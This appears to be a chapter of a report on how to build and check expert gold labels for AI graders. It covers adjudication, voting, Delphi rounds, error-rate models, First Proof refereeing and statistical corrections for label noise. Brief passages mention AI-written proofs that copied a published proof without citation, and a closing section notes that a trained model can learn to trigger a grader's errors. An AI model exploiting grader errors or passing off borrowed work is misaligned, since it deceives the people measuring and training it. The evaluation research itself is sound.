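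*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which studies how AI agents react to false accusations of error, sets out an adjudication protocol for 60 records of agents' work. The researchers fix the definitions before sampling and include records at every score level. Two experts score each record without seeing which agent produced it or what the automated grader decided, and they quote the message or action that supports each score. If they disagree, a third expert reads the original record and both experts' reasons, then decides. The team keeps the first two labels and a record of the adjudication.

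Showing the third expert the first two experts' reasons helps when one of them has missed a mistake, because the third can go straight to the passage in question. But the third verdict is then no longer independent, and a well-argued but wrong reason may persuade the third expert. The team could ask for the third verdict before revealing the reasons, just as experts can label an answer before seeing an AI's verdict on it.

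Nobody rereads an output when the first two experts agree on it, so a verdict they both got wrong goes uncorrected. If their errors are independent, they would agree on a wrong verdict only 1% of the time, but the problem is much larger if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Majority votes and shared errors

In a majority vote, three experts label every item, and the verdict given by at least two of them becomes the label. When verdicts are yes or no, this produces the same labels as using two readers and an independent third to settle their disagreements, because the third vote matters only when the first two differ. The error rate is again 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The 410 extra readings don't make the labels more accurate, but they show how often a third expert disagrees with two who agree.

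Now suppose that all three experts share half of their errors. They are then all wrong on the same 5% of outputs, and no vote can correct those. On the other 95%, each expert errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps each one's total at 10%. A majority is wrong on about 0.8% of these outputs. The final error rate is therefore about 5.8%, more than twice the rate when all errors are independent.

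| Rule | Readings for 500 outputs | Wrong labels if errors are independent | Wrong labels if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 500 | 10% | 10% |
| Two experts, third for splits | 1,047 to 1,090 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Majority of three | 1,500 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Two experts, infallible third for splits | 1,047 to 1,090 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Majority of five | 2,500 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

The right-hand column shows that more or better judges help little when the experts share errors. Even an infallible third reader lowers the error rate only from 5.8% to 5.3%, because the first two experts agreed on the remaining wrong labels. The money for a larger panel would probably be better spent on someone with a different background, or on rechecking a random sample of agreed labels.

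Agreement figures can't reveal this problem and may make it look like a strength. In this example, two experts with independent errors would give the same verdict on 82% of the outputs. If half of their errors are shared, they agree on 90.5%, even though the panel's majority labels are less accurate.

The calculation assumes that each output has a right verdict. When experts disagree about an output, the majority vote depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of qualified experts would pass an answer, a random panel of three passes it 65% of the time, and two such panels give opposite labels 46% of the time. The resulting label looks the same as one on which every expert in the field would agree.

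Votes can also fail to produce a winner. Three experts choosing among four ratings may pick three different ones, so the team needs a rule for that case in advance. The median is a sensible choice for ordered ratings, but it doesn't work for unordered categories such as types of error.

### Discussion until the experts agree

In a discussion, the experts first record their own verdicts, then compare reasons on the outputs where they differ until all accept one label. The best-known evidence that this corrects mistakes comes from diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that doctors grade from photographs. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) compared ophthalmologists' majority verdicts with a reference standard from retinal specialists, who had graded the images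 separately and then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

For moderate or worse disease, the ophthalmologists' majority had a specificity of 98.1% but a sensitivity of only 83.8%, so it missed about one case in six. Across all grades, the majority differed from the reference on 193 images. Krause and colleagues found that the most common reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which accounted for 36% of the differences. Image artefacts accounted for 20% and misclassified haemorrhages for 16%.

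Most of these are things one expert can point out to another. In a discussion, an expert who has spotted a microaneurysm can show it to the two who missed it, which a vote doesn't allow. Discussion can help in a similar way when only one of the mathematicians grading a proof has noticed a false step. However, the comparison probably overstates the benefit of discussion, because retinal specialists also have more training in reading these images than general ophthalmologists. It also assumes that the specialists' consensus was right.

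Krause and colleagues used a small set of adjudicated images to tune an automated system for grading retinopathy. Its area under the curve, the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, rose from 0.934 to 0.986 for moderate or worse disease. They had also switched to higher-resolution images, so the improvement can't all be attributed to adjudication. Still, the result suggests that developers can reserve expensive adjudication for a small calibration set and use ordinary labels elsewhere.

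In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) had 36 experts classify stages of sleep from recordings of patients' brain activity and other signals. The study covers 4,543 cases that went to adjudication, and some disagreements persisted after the experts had exchanged arguments. The experts' backgrounds, the quality of the data and the clarity of the guidelines all helped to predict both initial disagreement and whether it could be resolved, but not in the same way. Adjudication also significantly changed measures that doctors use to choose a treatment.

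If three experts still disagree after seeing one another's reasons and rereading the output, the item is probably contested, and forcing them to agree would discard that information. Their disagreement is less informative if the guidelines are unclear, because the experts may only be applying different definitions.

Discussion takes a lot of expert time because it occupies the whole panel at once. Three experts with independent error rates of 10% would fail to be unanimous on 27% of outputs, or 135 of 500. Discussing each one for ten minutes would take about 68 hours of expert time, on top of the original labelling. A senior or confident expert may also pressure someone who was right into changing their verdict. The final label is the same whether the others were convinced or just wanted to move on, so the team needs to keep the original verdicts and a note of what changed each expert's mind.

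### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts exchange reasons anonymously. Each expert privately gives a verdict and explains it. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the verdicts and reasons, without names, and each expert can revise their verdict. The facilitator repeats this for a fixed number of rounds or until enough of the panel agrees.

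Anonymity makes it harder for a senior expert to prevail by rank, but it doesn't stop people from moving toward the majority. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The highest initial estimate was 100 times the lowest, but by the last round it was only about twice the lowest. Nobody could check whether the experts had converged on the right number. For gold labels, the facilitator could weaken the majority's influence by circulating the reasons without the vote count.

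"Consensus" in a Delphi study often means less than unanimity. In *Defining consensus* (2014), Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 such studies and found a median threshold of 75% among those that used percent agreement. On a panel of eight, six experts would be enough, and someone using the resulting label wouldn't know that the other two disagreed unless the team reported the final count.

Delphi rounds suit experts who can't meet, but they are slow. Someone has to summarise the experts' reasons fairly, and busy experts may drop out at each round. If mostly dissenters drop out, agreement rises without anyone changing their mind. Several rounds would rarely be practical for thousands of narrow criteria, so the method makes more sense for a few difficult items or for agreeing on the marking scheme itself.

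### A senior adjudicator

Handing each disagreement to one senior expert is quicker than a group discussion. Goldfarb and colleagues use this method to build their "golden set", the labelled answers against which they calibrate graders of AI responses about the news.

Senior experts first explain how they judge real AI answers, and the team turns their reasoning into written standards with rating scales. Other experts, most of whom did not help write the standards, then independently label a varied set of answers and can explain each rating. A senior expert decides the items they disagree on. If the same standard keeps causing disagreement, the team revises its definition or rating scale and tries again. When the experts differ because more than one judgment is reasonable, the item goes to the larger group described earlier.

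The team aims for a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 between experts working independently. On held-out answers, two experts reached 0.83 when classifying the type of source an answer cited and 0.69 when judging whether the outlet was state-controlled. They reached 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65, just below the target, on which way it leaned politically.

Once the experts' labelling protocol is final, Goldfarb and colleagues change only the grader. This prevents a team from subtly cheating by adjusting the definition of a good answer until the grader's verdicts look right.

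When a panel relies on one adjudicator, that person's habits determine the label of every disputed item, even though the labels appear to come from the whole panel. If one of the psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries in AI responses had been the senior adjudicator, that psychiatrist's standard would have become the grader's target. Rotating adjudicators, or having two of them independently decide the same sample of disputes, would show how large this effect is.

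In the Thomson Reuters annotation workflow that Chen and colleagues describe, annotators begin with a calibration round to align their standards. After labelling, they reconcile differences as a group, and a neutral tie-breaker settles any that remain. The team calculates agreement before the labels are final and uses the reconciled set as the gold standard. A neutral tie-breaker has the advantage over an original annotator of not having already defended a verdict. But annotators can pick up a shared mistake in the calibration round along with a shared standard, so high agreement afterwards doesn't prove that the labels are accurate.

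### Estimating each expert's error rates

A majority vote counts every expert equally, although some are more accurate than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to weight experts without knowing the correct answers. Their method estimates each expert's accuracy from how often that expert agrees with the others. They illustrated it with anaesthetists' assessments of whether 45 patients were fit for a general anaesthetic.

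It starts with a provisional label for each output, usually the majority verdict, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the provisional labels as correct, and calculate each expert's sensitivity and specificity and the overall share of acceptable outputs.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is acceptable, given the verdicts it received.

The new probabilities replace the provisional labels, and the procedure returns to the first step. An output with an 80% probability of being acceptable now counts as 0.8 of an acceptable output and 0.2 of an unacceptable one. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

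The second step uses Bayes' rule:

probability acceptable = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Here π is the share of acceptable outputs, a is the probability of the experts' verdicts if the output is acceptable, and b is their probability if it isn't. Suppose half of all outputs are acceptable. One expert has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and two others have 70% for both. The accurate expert rejects an output and the other two pass it. Then a is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0245, and b is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0855. The output has a 22% chance of being acceptable, so the model labels it unacceptable even though two of the three experts passed it.

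The method needs at least three experts who label the same outputs. With two experts and yes-or-no verdicts, the data form a two-by-two table, which contains three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns (two rates for each expert and the share of acceptable outputs), so many different answers fit equally well. Three experts provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the rates but not to test the model's assumptions.

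The main assumption is that, for a given true verdict, experts err independently. If they don't, the model can give wrong estimates with high confidence. In the earlier example, where half of each expert's 10% error rate is shared, the model would estimate that each expert errs on only about 5% of outputs, because shared errors don't appear as disagreement and are counted as correct verdicts. When one expert avoids an error that the others share, the model can also count that expert as wrong, and it will then give them less weight on other outputs.

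Small calibration sets make estimates of an expert's accuracy less reliable. If an expert labels 100 outputs and only ten are unacceptable, the estimate of that expert's specificity rests on about ten verdicts. Adding a few outputs whose correct labels are already known, such as proofs with planted errors, helps anchor the statistical model's estimates and partly checks them. Fitting the model takes little computation, but having several experts label the same outputs is expensive.

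A Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has one true verdict, so it can't distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion. An expert who consistently holds a defensible minority view will therefore look unreliable. The model's probabilities describe only the uncertainty about that single verdict, and a team that rounds them to "acceptable" or "unacceptable" discards this information.

### Referees and editors at First Proof

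In First Proof's graded rounds, independent experts assess the solutions and a panel makes the final decision. *First Proof Second Batch* covers 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems in mathematics. The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, from lists that the problems' authors suggested. Two or three referees assessed each solution, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. Each solution had a random animal name, and only the editors knew which AI system had written it.

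Most of the refereeing took place at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Referees could ask one another for mathematical clarification, but they had to make their own judgments. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The editors then read the reports and issued one verdict per solution.

Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began, so the editors gave them a test for solutions with a mathematical error or gap. The revision was minor if a mathematician who knew the field could fix the problem so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. The editors also ruled that poor writing or citations alone could not lower the rating of a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions".

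This rule decided some awkward cases. Several solutions to the second problem closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One adapted parts of the proof line by line, including its labels, without citing it. According to the report, a journal would probably have immediately rejected such a submission from a human, but this solution received "minor revisions" because the mathematics was sound. Solutions with small mathematical gaps received the same rating, so it would be a poor gold label for a grader meant to detect only uncited borrowing or only mathematical gaps.

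The editors' single verdict could also hide disagreement between referees. One referee found a solution to the first problem essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions to the wording. The editors chose "minor revisions". First Proof published the referees' reports along with the verdicts, so anyone building a calibration set can see where the referees disagreed.

In the third batch, in October, about thirty experts again reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). One overall label would not have been enough, because a system could solve a problem without citing its sources adequately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the reviewers considered its citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil,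 an academic system built around several models, solved nine and had adequate citations in seven.

The organisers also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct and a declined problem scoring zero (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*). If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's expected score only if the proof was more likely to be right than wrong.

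First Proof's chart of the results shows average scores, which can let one dissenting referee outweigh a majority. Suppose two referees give a proof 1 and a third, who has found what looks like a fatal gap, gives it −1. A majority vote would pass the proof, but its average is 0.33, below the 0.5 mark. That seems sensible for proofs, where one real gap is enough to invalidate the argument, but it also lets one mistaken referee block a correct proof. The same average of 0.5 can also come from two referees with mild doubts or from one who is satisfied and one who is undecided.

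### Agreement measured after discussion

Suppose two experts label 100 outputs and agree on 80. They discuss the other 20 and settle 18 of them, which raises their agreement to 98%. That figure measures how well they resolved their differences. If two new experts labelled the same outputs independently, the best guess for their agreement would still be about 80%. A paper that reports only the higher figure makes its labels look much more reproducible than they are and sets a misleading standard for the grader.

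*ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, reports the agreement between its two main annotators before domain experts settled their disputes. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.75 for the logic of a conversation and 0.71 for its realism. The annotators had already reviewed disagreements and refined the guidelines in pilot rounds, so the figures measure agreement between independent verdicts made after that preparation.

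Agreement between the benchmark's grader and the adjudicated labels was 0.89 for logic, higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, which was 0.75. As in the Japanese study, the researchers compared the grader with labels that experts had already cleaned up. The researchers had also refined the grader's prompt on the same 300 conversations, which would tend to raise its agreement with the labels.

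To measure the reliability of adjudicated labels, a team has to give the same items to a second panel that repeats the whole procedure. Agreement between experts working independently doesn't measure this, because discussion may well make the labels more reproducible. Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*. Five panels of three retinal specialists each adjudicated the same 499 images. One panel met in person, and the other four worked remotely, reviewing disputed images in turn until they agreed.

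The remote panels' final grades matched those of the in-person panel with weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. This is strong evidence that different experts can produce nearly the same labels when they follow a well-defined adjudication procedure, although all the panels could still share an error. Panels that scored specific features of the disease needed fewer rounds than those that gave only an overall grade.

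In the NeurIPS experiments, the two committees often disagreed even though each could discuss papers internally, so discussion within a panel does not always produce labels that another panel would reproduce. Retinal grading has a defined scale and visible signs that one specialist can show another, but judging a legal memo's usefulness may be more like judging the merit of a conference paper. Nobody can tell from one panel's unanimous labels which of these two kinds of task the panel was doing.

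### Dropping the disputed items

A team can also avoid adjudication by keeping only the outputs on which its experts agreed. The remaining labels are more likely to be right, but the set becomes easier, because experts tend to disagree on borderline outputs, and many of those are probably hard for graders too.

Suppose a set has 800 clear items and 200 disputed ones that careful adjudication can settle. One grader is right on 95% of the clear items and 60% of the disputed ones, for an overall accuracy of 88%. A second is right on 93% and 75%, for 89.4%. If the team drops the disputed items, the first grader's measured accuracy rises to 95% and the second's to 93%. Both figures overstate accuracy on the full set, and the team would choose the first grader even though the second is more accurate overall.

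A benchmark built from First Proof's second batch shows how much this kind of filtering can remove. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built it to test whether graders could find the errors that the referees had identified. They started with the 39 solutions and, on the First Proof organisers' advice, left out one of the four AI systems because its proofs contained so many errors, which left about 30. They then kept a solution only if every referee had asked for major revisions or every referee had called it essentially flawless. This left 16 solutions, 13 of them flawed and three correct.

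The rule excludes proofs with split verdicts and, as described, also those for which every referee asked for minor revisions, such as one solution to the first problem. These are the proofs on which a grader most needs to tell a repairable gap from a serious one. The filtering suited the researchers' purpose, since a test of error-finding needs errors that experts agree on. But a good result on the 16 remaining proofs wouldn't show how a grader handles the excluded ones.

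Even unanimous referees may have missed errors. Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to merge the referees' reports into 24 distinct errors, and they count any objection that matches none of these as a false alarm. With a single run, their method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were valid by this standard. A direct grader found 54%, with 76% of its objections valid. If the referees overlooked a real gap, a grader's correct objection to it would count as a false alarm. This could realistically happen, since the mathematicians in Schmitt and colleagues' study often disagreed about errors in proofs.

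Three correct proofs are also far too few to estimate how often a grader rejects correct work. A grader that accepted all three could still have a true sensitivity as low as about 37%. The discarded solutions could have been kept as a second group, along with the referees' separate ratings. This would have added several more proofs whose mathematics the referees accepted, and developers could then report a grader's results on the clear and disputed proofs side by side.

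## Measuring a grader against labels that contain errors

Suppose every answer is either acceptable or not, and careful enough checking would show which. An expert's label can then be wrong. Developers rarely have a perfect answer key for counting these errors, but they can estimate the error rate from how often two experts agree.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human grades for 5,062 AI-written proofs of competition problems. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a written reason. About 10% of the proofs had two judges, who gave the same verdict on 90.4% of them.

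Suppose each judge is wrong with probability p, and the judges' errors are independent. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

The solution is p ≈ 0.05, so each judge would be wrong about 5% of the time. With roughly 500 double-graded proofs, that rate could be anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.5% because of sampling error alone.

The equation also assumes that judges err equally often on correct and flawed proofs. This is doubtful because Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements came from overlooked errors, which lead a judge to pass a flawed proof. If judges made only this kind of mistake, they would pass about 8% of the flawed proofs and never reject a correct one, but their overall error rate would still be about 5%.

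The independence assumption matters more, because experts who make the same mistake still agree. The hypothetical experts in the panel example were wrong 10% of the time and shared half of their errors, yet they agreed on 90.5% of outputs. Agreement of 90.4% therefore fits an error rate of 5% if errors are independent or 10% if half are shared, and double-grading more proofs would not show which is right.

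### What a score of 90.8% means

Dekoninck and colleagues used 292 of the labelled proofs to test automated graders. The best was GPT-5, whose majority verdict over five runs matched the labels 90.8% of the time. It might seem to be wrong on the other 9.2%, but the judges caused some of those mismatches. If g is the grader's true error rate, and its errors are independent of the judges', then:

0.908 = (1 − g) × 0.95 + g × 0.05

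This gives g ≈ 0.047, just under the judges' error rate of 5%. A perfect grader would score 95% against these labels. Because the test set is small, the true error rate could be between about 1% and 8% from sampling error alone.

The result changes a lot if the grader and the judges make the same mistakes. If both are wrong on a share x of the proofs, the grader's true error rate is 4.2% plus twice x. Since the judges are wrong on 5% of proofs, x can be at most 5%, so the grader's error rate could be anywhere from 4.2% to 14.2%.

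The AI help that the judges received may have led to shared mistakes. After several hundred proofs, the team began showing the judges summaries by OpenAI's o4-mini model, which pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges agreed with o4-mini's grading about as often after the change as before. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the comparison could miss a small one because the proofs graded before and after the change were different.

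A grader's errors are least likely to be independent of the judges' errors when it was trained on those judges' labels. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model this way, and its single-run score rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. The training rewarded it for matching the judges, so it may have learned some of their consistent errors along with the mathematics.

### Rare failures and shared mistakes

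A label error rate of 5% can badly distort a grader's measured specificity when bad answers are rare. If 100 of 1,000 answers are bad and experts mislabel 5% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones, they label 95 bad answers and 45 good ones as bad, for a total of 140. A perfect grader rejects all 100 bad answers and no others, but only 95 of those are among the 140 labelled bad, so its measured specificity is 68%.

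| Truly bad answers in 1,000 | Labelled bad | Truly bad among those | Perfect grader's measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| 100 | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 20 | 68 | 19 | 28% |

The perfect grader matches 95% of the labels in every row, so its accuracy does not reveal the problem. In Jain and colleagues' study of comments on students' programs, about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. If the labels for such a set were 95% accurate, no independent grader could have a measured specificity much above 61%.

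When a grader and an expert make the same mistakes, the grader looks better than it is. Suppose 100 answers are bad, and the expert and the grader both pass the same 20 and reject the other 80. The expert's labels then mark only 80 of the answers as bad, and the grader rejects all of them. Its measured specificity is 100%, but its true specificity is 80%. If the expert and the grader had each passed 20 bad answers independently, the grader would have rejected about 64 of the 80 labelled bad, and its measured specificity would have been about 80%, which is correct.

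Developers may therefore blame a good grader for the experts' random errors when its measured specificity is low, or trust a grader that shares the experts' consistent errors when its measured specificity is high. The second mistake is easier to make when the same features of an answer mislead both the grader and the experts. *JABER* (2026), which studies quality control for labels from people and AI, lists response length and presentation order among the influences that consistently bias AI graders. Fluent, confident answers can mislead experts too.

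Random label errors matter less when developers only want to know which of two graders is better. Outputs on which the graders agree don't affect the comparison. When they disagree and the label is wrong, the grader that was wrong gets the point instead of the one that was right. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a true gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to 4.5 on average, and the better grader usually stays ahead.

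Label errors that mostly go in one direction can reverse the choice. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) showed this with rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence in its answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen first chose rules using automatic labels, which counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed reference. People then judged the same answers. By their judgments, the automatic labels had rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

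The chosen rules beat the model's unadjusted confidence by 0.239 on the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) when scored against the automatic labels, but were worse by 0.103 when scored against the human labels. If a system gave only answers with at least 80% confidence, the rules would have withheld about 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat with new questions found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

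### Correcting the pass rate

The formula for recovering the true share of acceptable outputs follows from how a grader's pass rate arises. The grader passes acceptable outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and unacceptable ones at a rate of one minus its specificity:

observed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the standard correction:

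true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI graders. With the 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity in their example, the formula corrects a pass rate of 60% to (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 50%.

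The denominator measures how well the grader separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes both kinds equally often, which makes the formula unusable. A small denominator magnifies every uncertainty in the estimate. If developers measure the two rates on 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable outputs, the corrected estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even with unlimited grader verdicts.

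Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as correct. If some labels are wrong, the formula recovers the share of outputs that the experts would label acceptable, which may differ from the true share. The perfect grader in the earlier example passes 90% of the answers, which is the true share. Its measured sensitivity is 99.4% and its measured specificity is 67.9%, so the formula changes the estimate from 90% to 86%.

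The error can be much larger if developers reuse the measured rates for another model. Lee and colleagues recommend this formula partly because a grader's true sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when the share of good answers changes. But rates measured against faulty labels depend on that share, as the table shows. Suppose a new model gets half of its answers right, and the perfect grader passes exactly that half. With the old rates, the formula returns (0.50 + 0.679 − 1) / (0.994 + 0.679 − 1), or about 27%.

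### Correcting for the experts' errors as well

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) extend the correction to experts who make mistakes. In the simplest case, developers put the experts' own pass rate, sensitivity and specificity into the formula. The experts who labelled 86% of the answers acceptable have a sensitivity and specificity of 95% each, so the true share of acceptable answers is (0.86 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 90%.

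Recovering the grader's true sensitivity and specificity takes one more step. Suppose the grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity judges the same 1,000 answers, and its errors are independent of the experts' errors.

| | Labelled acceptable | Labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 771 | 69 |
| Grader rejects | 89 | 71 |

Taken at face value, the table gives a sensitivity of 771/860, or 90%, and a specificity of 71/140, or 51%. But the 840 answers that the grader passed include an unknown number G that are truly good and B that are truly bad. The experts label 95% of each kind correctly, so:

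771 = 0.95G + 0.05B

69 = 0.05G + 0.95B

Choi and colleagues write the expert error rates as a matrix and invert it, which amounts to solving these two equations together. The solution is G = 810 and B = 30. The same calculation for all 1,000 answers gives 900 good and 100 bad. The grader therefore passed 810 of the 900 good answers and 30 of the 100 bad ones, so its true accuracy is 90% on good answers and 70% on bad ones.

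The correction works only if the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the experts' mistakes, both among truly good answers and among truly bad ones. Suppose the expert and grader who pass the same 20 of 100 bad answers also judge 900 good answers, all of which the expert passes. If the grader passes 810 of the good ones, its true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 80%. Even with the expert's exact error rates, the matrix correction returns 92% and 100%, and neither figure would look suspicious. If the grader passed all 900 good answers, the correction would return an impossible sensitivity of 102%, which would reveal that an assumption was wrong.

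Developers also have to know the experts' error rates. Choi and colleagues point out that one noisy label per output is generally not enough to determine a model's true accuracy. Developers need repeated labels, adjudicated examples or further assumptions. The error rates must hold for the outputs on which the grader is being measured. If experts err on 5% of easy proofs and 20% of hard ones, a correction based on a mostly easy sample will be too small for the hard proofs.

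Labelling more outputs doesn't reduce uncertainty about the experts' error rates. Suppose developers estimate those rates from 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable outputs whose correct labels they know, and find that experts mislabel 5% of each kind. If 90% of the model's outputs are truly acceptable, the corrected figure would still have a margin of about ±4 points after the experts had labelled a million more. The correction also magnifies other errors more as experts get worse, because it divides by 0.9 when they mislabel 5% of each kind but by 0.6 when they mislabel 20%.

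### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the grader's pass rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Developers take the grader's average verdict on a large set of outputs. They then use the calibration set to find how far the experts' average lies above or below the grader's, and add that difference:

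estimate = grader's average on all outputs + (experts' average − grader's average) on the calibration set

If the grader passes 84% of 50,000 outputs, and the experts pass 86% of the calibration set while the grader passes 84% of it, the estimate is 86%. The method also works for numerical scores. It is most useful when the grader usually agrees with the experts, because the difference between their verdicts then varies little and a small calibration set is enough to estimate it precisely.

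The 90%/70% grader and the 95%-accurate experts would produce these figures on a set where 90% of the answers are good, so the estimate of 86% is four points too low. On a representative sample, the grader's two averages cancel out whatever verdicts the grader gives, which leaves the experts' pass rate and all of its bias. More grader verdicts narrow the confidence interval around 86%, not around the true 90%.

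The calibration set must also resemble the outputs being assessed. Suppose the labels are perfect, and a model gets 75% of the calibration answers right but only 50% of the new ones. The 90%/70% grader and the experts both pass 75% of the calibration answers, so the method makes no correction. The grader passes 60% of the new answers, and the method reports that figure. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50% if the grader's error rates are the same on both sets.

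*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for projects with few labels. It estimates a model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the labelled data make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. A version that groups outputs by the grader's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares corrections of this kind. Both papers treat the human label as the truth, so their methods can make better use of expert labels but can't detect errors in them.

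### How to spend a labelling budget

Developers who only want to know one model's accuracy may not need a grader. They could have experts label a random sample of the model's answers instead. For a model that is right half the time, 200 direct labels give a margin of about ±7 points. Using the same 200 labels to calibrate the 90%/70% grader gives ±9.

Choi and colleagues made this comparison for eight models on MMLU-Pro, with each model grading the other seven. Calibrating the grader required fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of the 56 pairings, even though the calculation assumed perfect labels and unlimited grader verdicts. It never required fewer on a benchmark that also included images. A grader's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether calibrating it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken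 four times as many labels as direct checking.

Lee and colleagues' formula implies that calibrating a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity can save labels only if both exceed about 85%, and at that level only when about half of the outputs are acceptable. The seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, were not good enough. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was. Calibration is also more worthwhile if developers can reuse it for many models or need the grader for training anyway.

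Developers building a calibration set can label many outputs once or fewer outputs several times. Suppose they can collect 600 labels, 90% of the outputs are truly acceptable, and experts independently mislabel 5% of the acceptable outputs and 5% of the unacceptable ones.

| Design | Outputs labelled | Expected share labelled acceptable | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 600 | 86.0% | ±2.8 points |
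| Two labels, a third for splits | About 286 | 89.4% | ±3.6 points |
| Three labels each, majority vote | 200 | 89.4% | ±4.3 points |

Labelling each item once gives the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is four points too low on average. Labelling each item twice, with a third label when the first two disagree, comes closest to the truth overall. With fewer than about 50 labels in total, single labels would do better, because sampling error would outweigh the bias. As the number of labels grows, sampling error shrinks but the bias doesn't, so the advantage of repeated labels increases, unless the experts share most of their errors, in which case there is no advantage.

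Developers who know the experts' error rates can instead collect one label per output and correct the estimate for those errors. The corrected estimate centres on 90% with a margin of about ±3.1 points, which is better than either design with repeated labels. A sensible compromise is to label most outputs once and a random portion twice, and estimate the error rates from the outputs labelled twice. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about 10% of the proofs overall, and about 35% in the pilot phase, when they were still refining the instructions.

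When bad answers are rare, second labels are most useful on the answers that experts rejected. In the example with 1,000 answers, 45 of the 50 label errors are among the 140 answers labelled bad. Rechecking those 140, or 14% of all the answers, could therefore find 90% of the errors. Reviewers should recheck all 140, including those the grader also rejected. The other five errors are bad answers that the experts passed, so developers still need to check a random sample of the answers that experts passed.

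A random calibration set may also contain too few unacceptable outputs to measure specificity well. For the 90%/70% grader and a model that is right 90% of the time, Lee and colleagues' allocation rule would divide 200 labels into about 150 acceptable outputs and 50 unacceptable ones, whereas a random sample would contain only about 20 unacceptable ones. An expert has to read each output to identify the unacceptable ones, so finding 50 could mean labelling about 500. Choi and colleagues leave this extra labelling out of their comparison, so they underestimate how much work calibration takes.

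### When the grader supplies the reward

A grader's errors distort benchmark scores. When the grader is used in training, its errors also change the model being trained, and the harm depends heavily on whether that model can learn to trigger them.

A model doesn't learn anything in particular from random errors. The usual training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. With random errors, correct attempts still score higher on average than incorrect ones. The difference is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model will learn when this difference is above zero, stall at zero and get worse below it. Experiments with programming tasks matched this prediction.

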